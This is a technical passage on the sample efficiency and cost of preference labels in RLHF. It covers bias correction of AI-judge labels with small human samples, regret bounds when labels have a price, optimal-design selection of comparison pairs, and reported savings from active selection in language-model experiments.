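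Conditioning the policy on the user can reduce this error. If half of users value only one response and half value only another, any policy that treats all users alike has an average reward of 0.5, while one that conditions on the user can reach 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes account of a user's groups, which may overlap, and prove that it achieves the minimum distortion for every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

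The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group has 1% of users, the total sample must be 100 times as large as it would be for the whole population treated as one group. Brodkey and colleagues ran a test in which they simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended writing, but the ratings let them measure average reward directly, which comparisons alone do not.

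### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

AI judges cost little per label, so the σ²/n term can become negligible, leaving bias as nearly all of the error. Adding different AI judges reduces this bias only partly, because they share many mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models answer questions from three language-inference tasks for which many human answers exist, and measured how far the panel's mix of answers was from the human mix. The panel came as close as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would on the three tasks. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

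A developer can measure the bias with a small sample of human judgments and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, it picks the longer answer 72% of the time, whereas people pick it 60% of the time. The AI judge's rate is about 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 70 − 12 = 58%.

If the AI judge and the people disagree on 20% of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.98 percentage points. The human labels alone would give 2.19 points. Matching the corrected estimate with only human labels would take about 610 of them, so the 10,000 AI labels add about as much precision as 110 more human labels. The uncorrected AI estimate has a standard error of 0.46 points but is wrong by about 12 points.

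Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO:

1. Compute the DPO loss on N pairs with AI labels.
2. Have the AI judge label the n human-labelled pairs as well, and compute the loss on them with each set of labels. The difference estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss.
3. Subtract this difference and train on the result.

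If the human-labelled pairs came from a different language model, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-labelled ones. Under suitable conditions on the policy class, the true reward lost compared with the best policy under the KL penalty is of order

(η/p_min)·[√(v/N) + √(ν·v/n) + √ν·W],

where v measures the richness of the policy class, ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and W is the error in the weights. Under weaker conditions, the terms with N and n shrink only as fourth roots.

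At ν = 0.2, each human label counts as much as five AI labels, and collecting many more than 5n AI labels brings little benefit. With correct weights, no bias term remains. However, the bound depends on p_min, the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any response. For a language model, p_min is so small that the bound is useful only for its dependence on n, N and ν. Also, ν can't be small for close pairs, even if the judge is unbiased. For example, at a gap of 0.5 and b = 1, two people with identical preferences who label independently disagree 47% of the time.

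In the experiments, Xia and colleagues deliberately biased each AI judge and supplied reliable labels for 20% of the data. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat a comparison answer.

| Task | Bias of the AI judge | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | Only reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
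| Dialogue | Favours text it finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 28% and 55% of the gap to training entirely on reliable labels. On summaries, correction with 10% reliable labels reached 73.4%, slightly more than the 72.5% that simple mixing reached with 30%. A second AI judge, not used in training, rated the two about equal. Each result comes from a single training run. The "reliable" labels came from other AI models, so the experiments test whether the method can recover one model's preferences from another's.

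The main comparisons also omit a model trained only on the reliable 20%. This omission matters because these AI judges disagreed with the reliable labels on 33% to 37% of pairs. For estimating a single win rate near 50%, the full correction is noisier than the human labels alone once disagreement exceeds about 25%, unless the bias is large. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected AI judge has lower variance than human labels only for some combinations of error rates. Giving the AI labels less weight avoids this added noise but also reduces how much they contribute to the estimate.

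Correction makes AI labels agree with human labels, including the human mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove human error as well when its rates are known, provided that human and AI mistakes are independent given the right answer. If people and AI judges both favour long answers, that condition fails and the shared bias remains.

### How many human labels a judge can save

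With unlimited free AI labels and the best possible weight on them, the number of human labels needed to estimate an average falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human labels. In the example with 500 human labels, ρ² is 0.34, so the AI judge could replace at most about a third of them.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can save more than half of the human labels needed to measure how often the model's answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge with the same 90% accuracy might reject all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. The squared correlation ρ² between its verdicts and the human labels is then 0.44, so the developer still needs 56% of the labels. If the model and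 judge are both 99% accurate, ρ² is still just under one half.

In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the limit allows. The theorem concerns evaluation, so it does not directly limit how many labels preference training needs. It also allows larger savings when a strong model judges a much weaker one. Human labels are hardest to replace when no stronger judge exists, which may be the case for a laboratory's newest model.

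## When every label has a price

The bounds so far assume a fixed number of labels. A developer who pays for each label also has to decide how many to buy. The right number depends on how much use the finished policy will get, because a small flaw does far more total harm in a policy that answers a billion questions than in one that answers a thousand.

### Adding the label bill to the regret

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, put both costs into one number. Their learner acts for T rounds, sees a reward only if it pays a price c, and tries to minimise

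total loss = true reward lost over T rounds + c × number of labels bought.

The price c is in units of reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, c = 1 means that the price of a label equals the reward lost by giving the worst possible response once instead of the best.

The simplest plan is to buy m labels and then act for T rounds without buying more. In the worst case, a policy learned from m labels with noise σ loses about σ/√m per round, leaving out constants. The total loss is then

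cm + Tσ/√m.

This is smallest when one more label costs exactly as much as it saves, that is, when c = Tσ/(2m^(3/2)). Solving for m gives

m = (Tσ/2c)^(2/3), with a total loss of 3cm, or about 1.9·c^(1/3)·(Tσ)^(2/3).

The table uses T = 1,000,000.

| Price c | Noise σ | Labels to buy | Label bill | Reward lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
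| 2 | 1 | 3,970 | 7,900 | 15,900 | 23,800 |

Doubling the noise raises both the ideal number of labels and the total loss by 59%. Restoring the original accuracy would take four times as many labels, about 25,200, and bring the total loss to 37,800. So when labels get noisier, it is best to buy somewhat more of them and accept a less accurate policy. The exact number matters little, since buying twice the ideal number raises the total loss by 14% and buying half raises it by 11%.

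### Why the loss grows as the two-thirds power of T

When labels are free, worst-case regret grows as √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to the regret incurred in telling two close options apart. Trying the slightly worse option adds only the small gap between them when feedback is free, but when feedback has a price c, every observation adds at least c, however small the gap.

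The hardest gap is now about (c/T)^(1/3), or 0.01 in the example with c = 1. Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 labels, which cost 10,000. Choosing the worse option for a million rounds loses the same amount in reward. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) uses this dilemma to prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case total loss below the order of c^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

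They also show that many standard learning methods can reach this rate if the developer stops buying labels partway through. If a method's regret after n rounds is at most K√n, the developer buys labels for the first (TK/2c)^(2/3) rounds and then runs the method without new ones. The proof requires that the average regret doesn't increase once the labels stop.

This rule's weakness is that K comes from a conservative theorem. With two options, T = 10,000, c = 1 and a 5% failure probability, the formula that Tucker and colleagues use in their experiments gives K ≈ 41. The learner then buys about 3,450 labels, compared with about 290 if K were 1. The number is also the same whether the options are easy or hard to tell apart.

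### When to stop buying

If every round presents the same choice and rewards don't drift, a learner gains nothing by spreading its label purchases over time. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that for any strategy there is another that buys all its labels first, then repeats a single action, and has no higher expected loss. The proof moves all the labelled rounds to the front, which doesn't change what the learner observes because unlabelled rounds give it no information. The learner then picks one of the original strategy's unlabelled actions at random and repeats it, which has the same expected reward as the original sequence.

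The remaining problem is when to stop buying labels. Krueger and colleagues point out that one label rarely changes which option looks best, so its benefit on its own seems to be close to zero. A learner that buys a label only when its expected benefit exceeds c therefore stops too early. Under their *mind-changing cost heuristic*, the learner instead estimates how many labels in a row would bring the second-best option level with the best, and buys only if that series costs less than a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now.

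In tests over 10,000 rounds at label prices of 2 and 50, this heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across prices than methods that ignore the price.

Tucker and colleagues propose a rule that stops buying labels when one option is clearly better, or when the largest plausible gap between the options is so small that finding the better one would cost more than choosing the wrong one. A more flexible version buys a label if it would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than the label's price, c. In simulations, neither this version nor the mind-changing heuristic was always better. The heuristic committed sooner and chose the wrong option more often, which hurt most when the gap was large or many rounds remained.

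The flexible version can also use context. On recorded data from Yahoo's front page, where the task was to choose an article for each visitor, it did about as well as a linear model that got all the data for free. The rule that buys a fixed number of labels did poorly because it bought too many.

In tasks with several steps, some labels are not worth buying at any price. The opening position in chess occurs in every game, so learning its reward cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a small environment in which only the last two positions depended on the learner's choices. Methods that estimated the value of each label did better there, but in a plain chain of positions they bought too many labels and did worse than methods that simulated whole buying plans. When labels were expensive, buying none did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn that these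 experiments are not a rigorous comparison.

The price of a label can also differ between responses. An annotator can check a short factual answer quickly, while a legal argument may need an expert. For unrelated options, Schur and colleagues' bound depends on the sum of the prices, so ten answers at $2 each and one at $100 add up to $120. If the options' rewards are related, the learner can judge an expensive option partly from cheaper ones like it, and the bound can be much lower.

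### How a margin reduces the bill

Suppose the developer knows that the better of two responses leads by at least Δ. By the voting bound, the chance of keeping the worse one falls as e^(−mΔ²/8), so at a gap of Δ the total loss is at most about

cm + TΔ·e^(−mΔ²/8).

The best number of labels is now

m = (8/Δ²)·log(TΔ³/8c),

which grows only logarithmically with T. At Δ = 0.5, c = 1 and a million rounds, it is about 310, and a billion rounds raise it only to about 530.

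| Gap Δ | Labels to buy | Bound on total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 310 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 3,900 | 4,700 |
| 0.05 | 8,800 | 12,000 |

When the gap is 0.01, choosing by coin toss loses 5,000 on average over a million rounds. Using the best number of labels, about 100, reduces this only to about 4,900, so labels save little when the gap is this small.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) gives a related result for rewards that are linear in d features. Its method needs on the order of d²/Δ² labels, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of T. The guarantee can fail with a fixed probability, and the loss may then continue for all T rounds. Making that risk negligible requires a failure probability of about 1/T, which brings back the factor log T.

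Developers seldom know the margin. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) starts with a guess of 1/2 and halves it until the learned model passes a check. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of labels, because each attempt takes about four times as many labels as the one before, so the final attempt uses most of them.

Ties are harder to handle. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that when the learner has to request feedback, problems with several equally good options differ fundamentally from problems with a single best one. This difference doesn't exist in the standard problem, where feedback arrives automatically. A learner that keeps buying labels until it can tell which of two equally good responses is better would never stop, so it needs a stopping rule. Near-ties are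 common in open-ended writing, so this is probably the normal case for language models.

### Rewards that may change

Buying all the labels first is risky if people's needs change later. Theorists study an extreme version in which an adversary can change the rewards every round. They compare the learner with the best fixed rule in hindsight, so low regret doesn't mean the learner kept up with every change.

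In bandits with paid observations, the learner may pay c to see the reward of any option, including ones it did not choose. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give one algorithm for both situations. With K options, its total loss is at most of order

- (cK·log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T·log K) for adversarial rewards, matching an earlier bound;
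- max(c, 1)·K·log K·log T/Δ² for random rewards with a fixed distribution and a single best option that leads by Δ.

If we leave out constants and set K = 16 and c = 1, the adversarial bound over a million rounds is about 37,000. The bound for random rewards is about 2,500 at Δ = 0.5 but 61,000 at Δ = 0.1, so a margin of 0.1 doesn't improve the guarantee. Over a billion rounds, a margin of 0.1 does improve it, because the adversarial bound rises to about 3.6 million, while the bound for random rewards at Δ = 0.1 rises only to about 92,000.

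In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) extend these results to choices that depend on context, such as a user's request. They describe each context by d numbers and assume that each option's reward is a different linear function of them. For adversarial rewards, both of their algorithms have a total loss of order (cKd)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a better order. For random rewards with a margin in every context, they show that the total cost of labels alone must reach about cKd·log T/Δ² in some cases. Ordinary regret would have Δ in place of Δ², because each observation of a worse option would add only the gap in reward.

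The two algorithms miss this target in different ways:

- An algorithm that uses one observation rate for all contexts has the right dependence on T, but its bound contains 1/μ², where μ is the probability of the rarest context. If one kind of request makes up a millionth of the total, this factor is 10¹².
- An algorithm that sets a separate observation rate for each option and context avoids that factor, but its bound grows as log³T instead of log T. For a million rounds, this makes it about 190 times the target.

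The separate rates suit language models better, since rare prompts together make up a large share of use. But both guarantees assume that the learner knows the exact distribution of contexts, and no developer of a general assistant knows it.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A learner can save money by skipping comparisons whose result it can already predict. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) applies this idea to sequences of actions. In each round, the learner produces one sequence with its latest policy and another with the previous round's policy. It then draws random pairs of reward functions that fit the labels so far and calculates how much the two functions in a pair disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the sequences. It asks a person to compare the sequences only if this disagreement exceeds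 a threshold.

A lower threshold means more questions and less regret. With a threshold of T^(−β), where β is at most 1/2, and considering only the dependence on T,

- regret is of order T^(1−β);
- the number of labels is of order T^(2β).

Wu and Sun cite a lower bound showing that no method can improve on this tradeoff. They don't put a price on labels, but the table includes one and covers a million rounds.

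| β | Labels | Regret | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 | 31,600 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,010 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 |

At c = 1, the best choice is β = 1/3, where both costs are of order T^(2/3). Asking selectively therefore has the same worst-case rate as buying all the labels first. If labels are nearly free, asking every time is better.

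The other factors in the theorem are too large for it to predict how many labels the learner would actually need. The number of labels in the formula is proportional to d⁴ and to a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. With ten features, rewards limited to a range of 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the formula gives about 3.7 billion labels for a million rounds, so it doesn't show that the learner would skip any questions. The rule is still practical, because a developer can train several reward models and measure how much they disagree.

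Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place a similar test between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects a numerical reward for everything it tries. Their interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions and handles each request as follows:

1. If all the plausible functions nearly agree on the reward, measured relative to a fixed reference sequence, it returns that value without asking anyone.
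2. Otherwise, people compare the new sequence with the reference many times. The interface converts the win rate into a reward and discards the functions that don't fit.

The learning algorithm needs as many trials in its environment as it would with true rewards. The number of human comparisons is at most of order D²/(a²·g²), where D measures the richness of the reward class, a is the smallest slope of the preference curve and g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. This bound doesn't depend on the number of trials, so if the environment is hard to learn but the reward is simple, the algorithm can run more trials without needing more comparisons.

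Human labels can still outnumber trials. For a task with S situations, A actions and H steps, Wang and colleagues obtain bounds of order H³SA/ε² trials and H²S²A²/(a²ε²) comparisons. With S = 100, A = 4, H = 50 and a = 0.2, the bound on comparisons is 200 times the bound on trials, because each combination of situation and action has its own unknown reward. The reference also comes from a random policy, and if good behaviour nearly always beats it, a is tiny and the number of comparisons rises steeply.

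In practice, human labeling can be greatly reduced. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, cite experiments from 2017 in which people judged less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment. They point out that once the reward has been estimated from people's answers, the policy can be trained for many rounds without new labels.

### From labels to money

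The following calculations assume that a human comparison costs $10, as in the earlier budget example, and an AI judgment costs one cent. Actual prices vary with response length and the expertise required, but each total is proportional to the price per label.

The first row of the table uses the earlier large-sample figure of 48,000 comparisons for learning 100 weights at b = 1.

| Target | Comparisons | Human labels | AI labels |
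|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features, error 0.1 | 48,000 | $480,000 | $480 |
| 100 features, error 0.05 | 192,000 | $1.9 million | $1,920 |
| 4,000 features, error 0.1 | 1.9 million | $19 million | $19,200 |

The human labels in the first row cost close to the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller data contract. Wu and Sun put the human feedback behind InstructGPT at only about 30,000 instances, which would cost about $300,000 at $10 each. If a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, every cost in the table would be at least four times as high.

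Whether such a purchase is worthwhile depends on how much money a better answer is worth. Suppose raising the true reward of one answer from 0 to 1 is worth $1, the model will give a billion answers, and σ = 1. The formula for m then gives about 136,000 human labels. They cost $1.4 million, and the remaining errors cost another $2.7 million. If the same improvement is worth only one cent per answer, the number drops to 6,300 labels, which cost $63,000. With d unknown features instead of one unknown quantity, the number of labels and the total loss both rise by a factor of about d^(1/3).

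At one cent per label and $1 per unit of reward, the formula gives an optimum of about 13.6 million AI labels, and the total loss falls from $4.1 million to $410,000. The total scales with the cube root of the price, so a price 1,000 times lower reduces the total only tenfold.

This comparison also assumes that AI labels are unbiased. If their bias makes the average answer worse by more than about 0.004, the extra loss over a billion answers exceeds the $3.7 million saved. Human labels are then cheaper overall, unless a small human sample can correct the bias.

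## Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of labels and has a much larger pool of unlabelled pairs must choose which pairs to label. Most developers choose at random. Statisticians have long studied better ways to choose, in a field called optimal design, and the theory applies to reward models with little change. Experiments with language models have given mixed results.

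### The information in one comparison

Take linear rewards at b = 1. Let v be the difference between two responses' features and p the probability that the first response wins. Comparing them adds

p(1 − p)·vvᵀ

to the information matrix M, where vvᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of v's entries. With enough labels, the inverse of M approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The standard error of the estimated gap for any pair with feature difference u is then √(uᵀM⁻¹u).

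*Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that an ideal comparison has both a large feature difference and an uncertain winner. These conditions conflict because widening the difference usually makes the winner more predictable. With a single feature of weight 1, a comparison at gap g carries information g²·p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, 0.44 at a gap of 2.4 and 0.09 at a gap of 6. The maximum is near 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, so pairs with an intermediate gap are best for measuring a weight.

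With several features, one also has to decide which uncertainty to reduce. Two criteria are common:

- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M. This minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error of any pair's estimated gap.

Suppose two features matter, whether an answer cites a source and whether it includes a worked example. Each available pair of answers differs in only one of them. The probability p that a labeler prefers one answer to the other is close to 1/2, so p(1 − p) is about 1/4. The developer can have 100 comparisons labeled.

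| Comparisons varying the source / the example | Determinant of M | Standard error, source | Standard error, example | Standard error of a gap involving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.20 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 90 / 10 | 56 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 50 / 50 | 156 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Moving from 90/10 to an even split makes the first weight slightly less certain and the second much more certain. The even split is better by both criteria.

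The D-optimal and G-optimal splits can differ when the odds differ between pairs. If the worked example is worth 2 points, its pairs have p = 0.88 and p(1 − p) = 0.105, so each label on them carries less information. The D-optimal split is still 50/50, but the G-optimal split over these two kinds of pair puts about 70% of the labels on the worked-example pairs, because the worked example's weight takes more labels to measure as precisely as the other weight.

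The weights p(1 − p) depend on the true rewards, which the developer doesn't know before buying labels. The developer can label a first batch, estimate the rewards from it, and use the estimates to design the next batch. Another option is to leave the weights out, but *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that such a design is not guaranteed to be optimal. That paper's method keeps the weights and also chooses which annotator judges each pair.

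### Choosing the whole set in advance

Annotation contracts often require the developer to submit all the pairs at once. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, design a method for this case, called ODPO:

1. Generate several responses to every prompt, turn each into a list of features, and calculate the feature difference for every pair of responses to the same prompt.
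2. Find a nearly G-optimal way to divide the budget among the pairs, with each p(1 − p) left out. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm does this by repeatedly finding the pair whose gap is least certain and shifting some of the budget towards it.
3. Send each pair to annotators as many times as its share of the budget requires.
4. Fit the reward model once, by maximum likelihood, and choose the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

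Simple regret here is the loss on the worst prompt instead of the average over prompts, so a bound on it is stricter than most of the earlier bounds. The proof bounds this loss by the product of the error in the estimated weights and the largest remaining uncertainty about any pair. The error, measured relative to the data, is of order √d, and an optimal design reduces the uncertainty to √(d/T) with T labels. The regret is therefore of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

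Scheid and colleagues also prove that for every method there are cases with a regret of at least

d·e^(−5)/(4√T),

provided that d is at least 16 and T at least d². The rate is thus the best possible, and it matches the d²/ε² labels of the online methods even though nobody looks at a label before choosing the next pair. Like theirs, this bound has no coverage factor.

The constants in these bounds are loose. Rewards in this analysis lie between −1 and 1, so regret can't exceed 2, but with 100 features the upper bound stays above 2 until T reaches about 33 million. Even without logarithmic factors, the two bounds differ by a factor of nearly 18,000. Because reward gaps can't exceed 2 either, the weights p(1 − p) vary only between 0.105 and 0.25, which limits the harm from leaving them out. With larger gaps, an unweighted design could use many of its comparisons on pairs with an obvious winner.

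The method also needs the whole pool of pairs at the start. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary can choose them, the worst-prompt regret may not shrink at all as T grows, because a feature that varies in only one prompt gets only one label.

### Spending more on close pairs

A G-optimal design keeps assigning labels to a pair as long as its gap is uncertain, even when the order is already clear. For example, if the plausible gaps for one pair run from 1 to 5, the first response is better. If the plausible gaps for another pair run from −0.1 to 0.3, the order is still unclear, even though that interval is ten times narrower.

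Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore look at where each interval lies as well as how wide it is. Their greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

Once this value is negative, the interval excludes zero and the rule stops buying labels for the pair.

In their example, each of d pairs varies a different feature. The gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. To order every pair correctly, the G-optimal rule needs about d/ε² labels because it spreads them almost evenly, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

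This saving depends on the goal of ordering every pair correctly. Getting the last pair wrong loses only 0.1 in reward. A developer who accepts that loss can ignore the pair and stop after about 100 labels under either rule, so the example doesn't show a 50-fold saving in regret.

Choosing only close pairs can also fail. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, 40 of 100 pairs were hard to order, and all 40 lay along a single direction, different from that of the true weights. A rule that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap mostly chose these pairs, left many easy pairs uncertain, and did much worse than the other methods.

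### Gathering behaviour before asking anyone

For an agent that acts over many steps, the developer has to produce the behaviour before people can compare it. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) separates producing the behaviour from comparing it. Its algorithm, REGIME, first learns how the environment responds to actions, without reward information. It then repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that the earlier picks cover poorly. After running all the chosen policies, it sends the recorded pairs of behaviour to people, fits a reward model to their comparisons and uses that model to train the final policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest the same selection rule for single responses.

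The saving comes from not asking people about things the environment can reveal. For a task with S situations and A actions, an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues collects new labels in every round. It needs on the order of

(S²·A·d + κ²d²)/ε²

pairs of behaviour and the same number of human labels, where κ is one over the smallest slope of s. REGIME needs as many pairs of behaviour but only κ²d²/ε² labels. With S = 100, A = 4, d = 10 and κ = 10, people judge 41 times fewer pairs. Both formulas leave out the number of steps, which enters REGIME's full bound as a fifth power, so the ratio is more informative than either total.

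A chatbot that answers a single question has no environment to learn, so this saving disappears. Annotators can still work in parallel without waiting for the next round of training, and the same recorded behaviour can be reused for several reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. However, a method that ignores rewards also uses labels on behaviour that no good policy would choose.

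### Three votes on one pair or three pairs

Suppose 25% of labels are flipped at random. If an annotator's preference is recorded three times, with independent flips, the majority is wrong with probability

0.25³ + 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 = 15.6%.

At every flip rate q below one half, labeling three separate pairs once each provides more information than labeling one pair three times and taking the majority vote. Voting makes each label more accurate but leaves the developer with fewer labels. At q = 0.25, by the (1 − 2q)² measure from the earlier section on flips, the voted label is worth 0.6875² = 0.47 of a clean label, while the three separate labels are worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Separate pairs are better by a factor of about 2.5 at q = 0.05 and 1.4 at q = 0.4.

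Part of the loss comes from the vote itself, since a 3–0 result is stronger evidence than a 2–1 result and a majority label hides the difference. It also matters whether the three labels repeat one person's preference or come from three people who each form their own. These are the values for close pairs at q = 0.25:

| How the developer uses three labels | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 0.75 |
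| Three people judge one pair, all labels kept | 0.75 |
| Three people judge one pair, only the majority kept | 0.56 |
| One preference recorded three times, vote counts kept | 0.52 |
| One preference recorded three times, only the majority kept | 0.47 |

Keeping every individual label is therefore better than storing only a verdict. If three people judge a pair independently and the developer keeps all their labels, repetition loses no information about that pair's gap, which is why ODPO can label the same pair several times and still be optimal. In a pool that nobody has designed, new pairs also have the advantage of varying other features.

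*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that, for classification in general, it is better to label many examples once when examples are cheap, annotation is expensive and the workers are good enough. But in *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that relabelling old examples became more important as the noise increased. The two results are compatible because the (1 − 2q)² measure assumes a learner that uses noisy labels efficiently. If a neural network memorises wrong labels instead, relabelling old examples may help more than labelling new ones.

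Collecting several votes on the same pair can also be worthwhile when new pairs are expensive. At q = 0.25, three votes on one pair give more information per dollar than one vote on each of three pairs if producing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it once. This holds even if the developer keeps only the majority vote. Language models produce responses for far less than people charge to judge them, but a robot trial or a laboratory test could cost more than the judgment.

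Repeated labels can help estimate the flip rate, find near-ties, and show whether an annotator agrees with others or with their own earlier answers. They are also useful in a small test set, where one wrong label can change which of two models appears better. Repeating a few hundred pairs can be enough for these purposes, leaving the rest of the budget for new pairs.

### Ranking several responses at once

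A person can rank K responses instead of choosing between two. The usual model is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. The person ranks a response first with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its true reward, then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on until all K are ranked.

A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise results. InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into these pairs and trained on them as if they were ordinary comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, but that maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking gives a lower variance when there are many labels. How much lower is easiest to calculate when the responses are about equally good:

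| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth in separate comparisons, split into pairs | Worth in separate comparisons, full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 21 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

The full likelihood extracts about 6% more information from four responses and 14% more from nine. Counting the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as 36 independent labels would be a larger mistake. The pairs carry less information than 11 independent labels, so the calculated error bars would be too narrow by a factor of 1.8.

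Ranking is worthwhile if sorting four responses takes less time than 3.8 separate comparisons. That seems likely when reading takes up most of the annotator's time, because the annotator reads four responses instead of seven or eight. It becomes less likely as K grows. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small K because people have trouble holding many items in mind, and they cite advice to rank no more than seven. Splitting a ranking into pairs also has the advantage of requiring only the pairwise probabilities to be right, whereas the full likelihood needs the whole Plackett-Luce model to hold.

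### What active selection has saved in experiments

The largest reported reduction in labels is tenfold, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small reward predictors estimated which response would win each possible comparison. The algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the predictors disagreed most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, it chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive" with "Positive sentiment". With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline method that used 200,000.

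The tenfold saving is measured against an offline method, so it combines the gains from online learning with those from choosing which responses to compare. The offline method drew all its pairs from the initial model, while the new one updated its policy after every 64 labels and used a modified training rule to keep performance from collapsing. A version with these features that chose two of the 16 responses at random also did much better than the offline method. Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and selection with large gains. They say earlier work reported savings of two to five times, and they predict a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, which extrapolates well beyond their 200,000 training prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the results, so the savings with human annotators could be different.

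Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules with random choice in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 language models and had an AI judge label the chosen pairs. They used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 on the four-benchmark average and below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as insignificant.

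| Pairs chosen | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, without labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better DPO model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of the full dataset without active selection.

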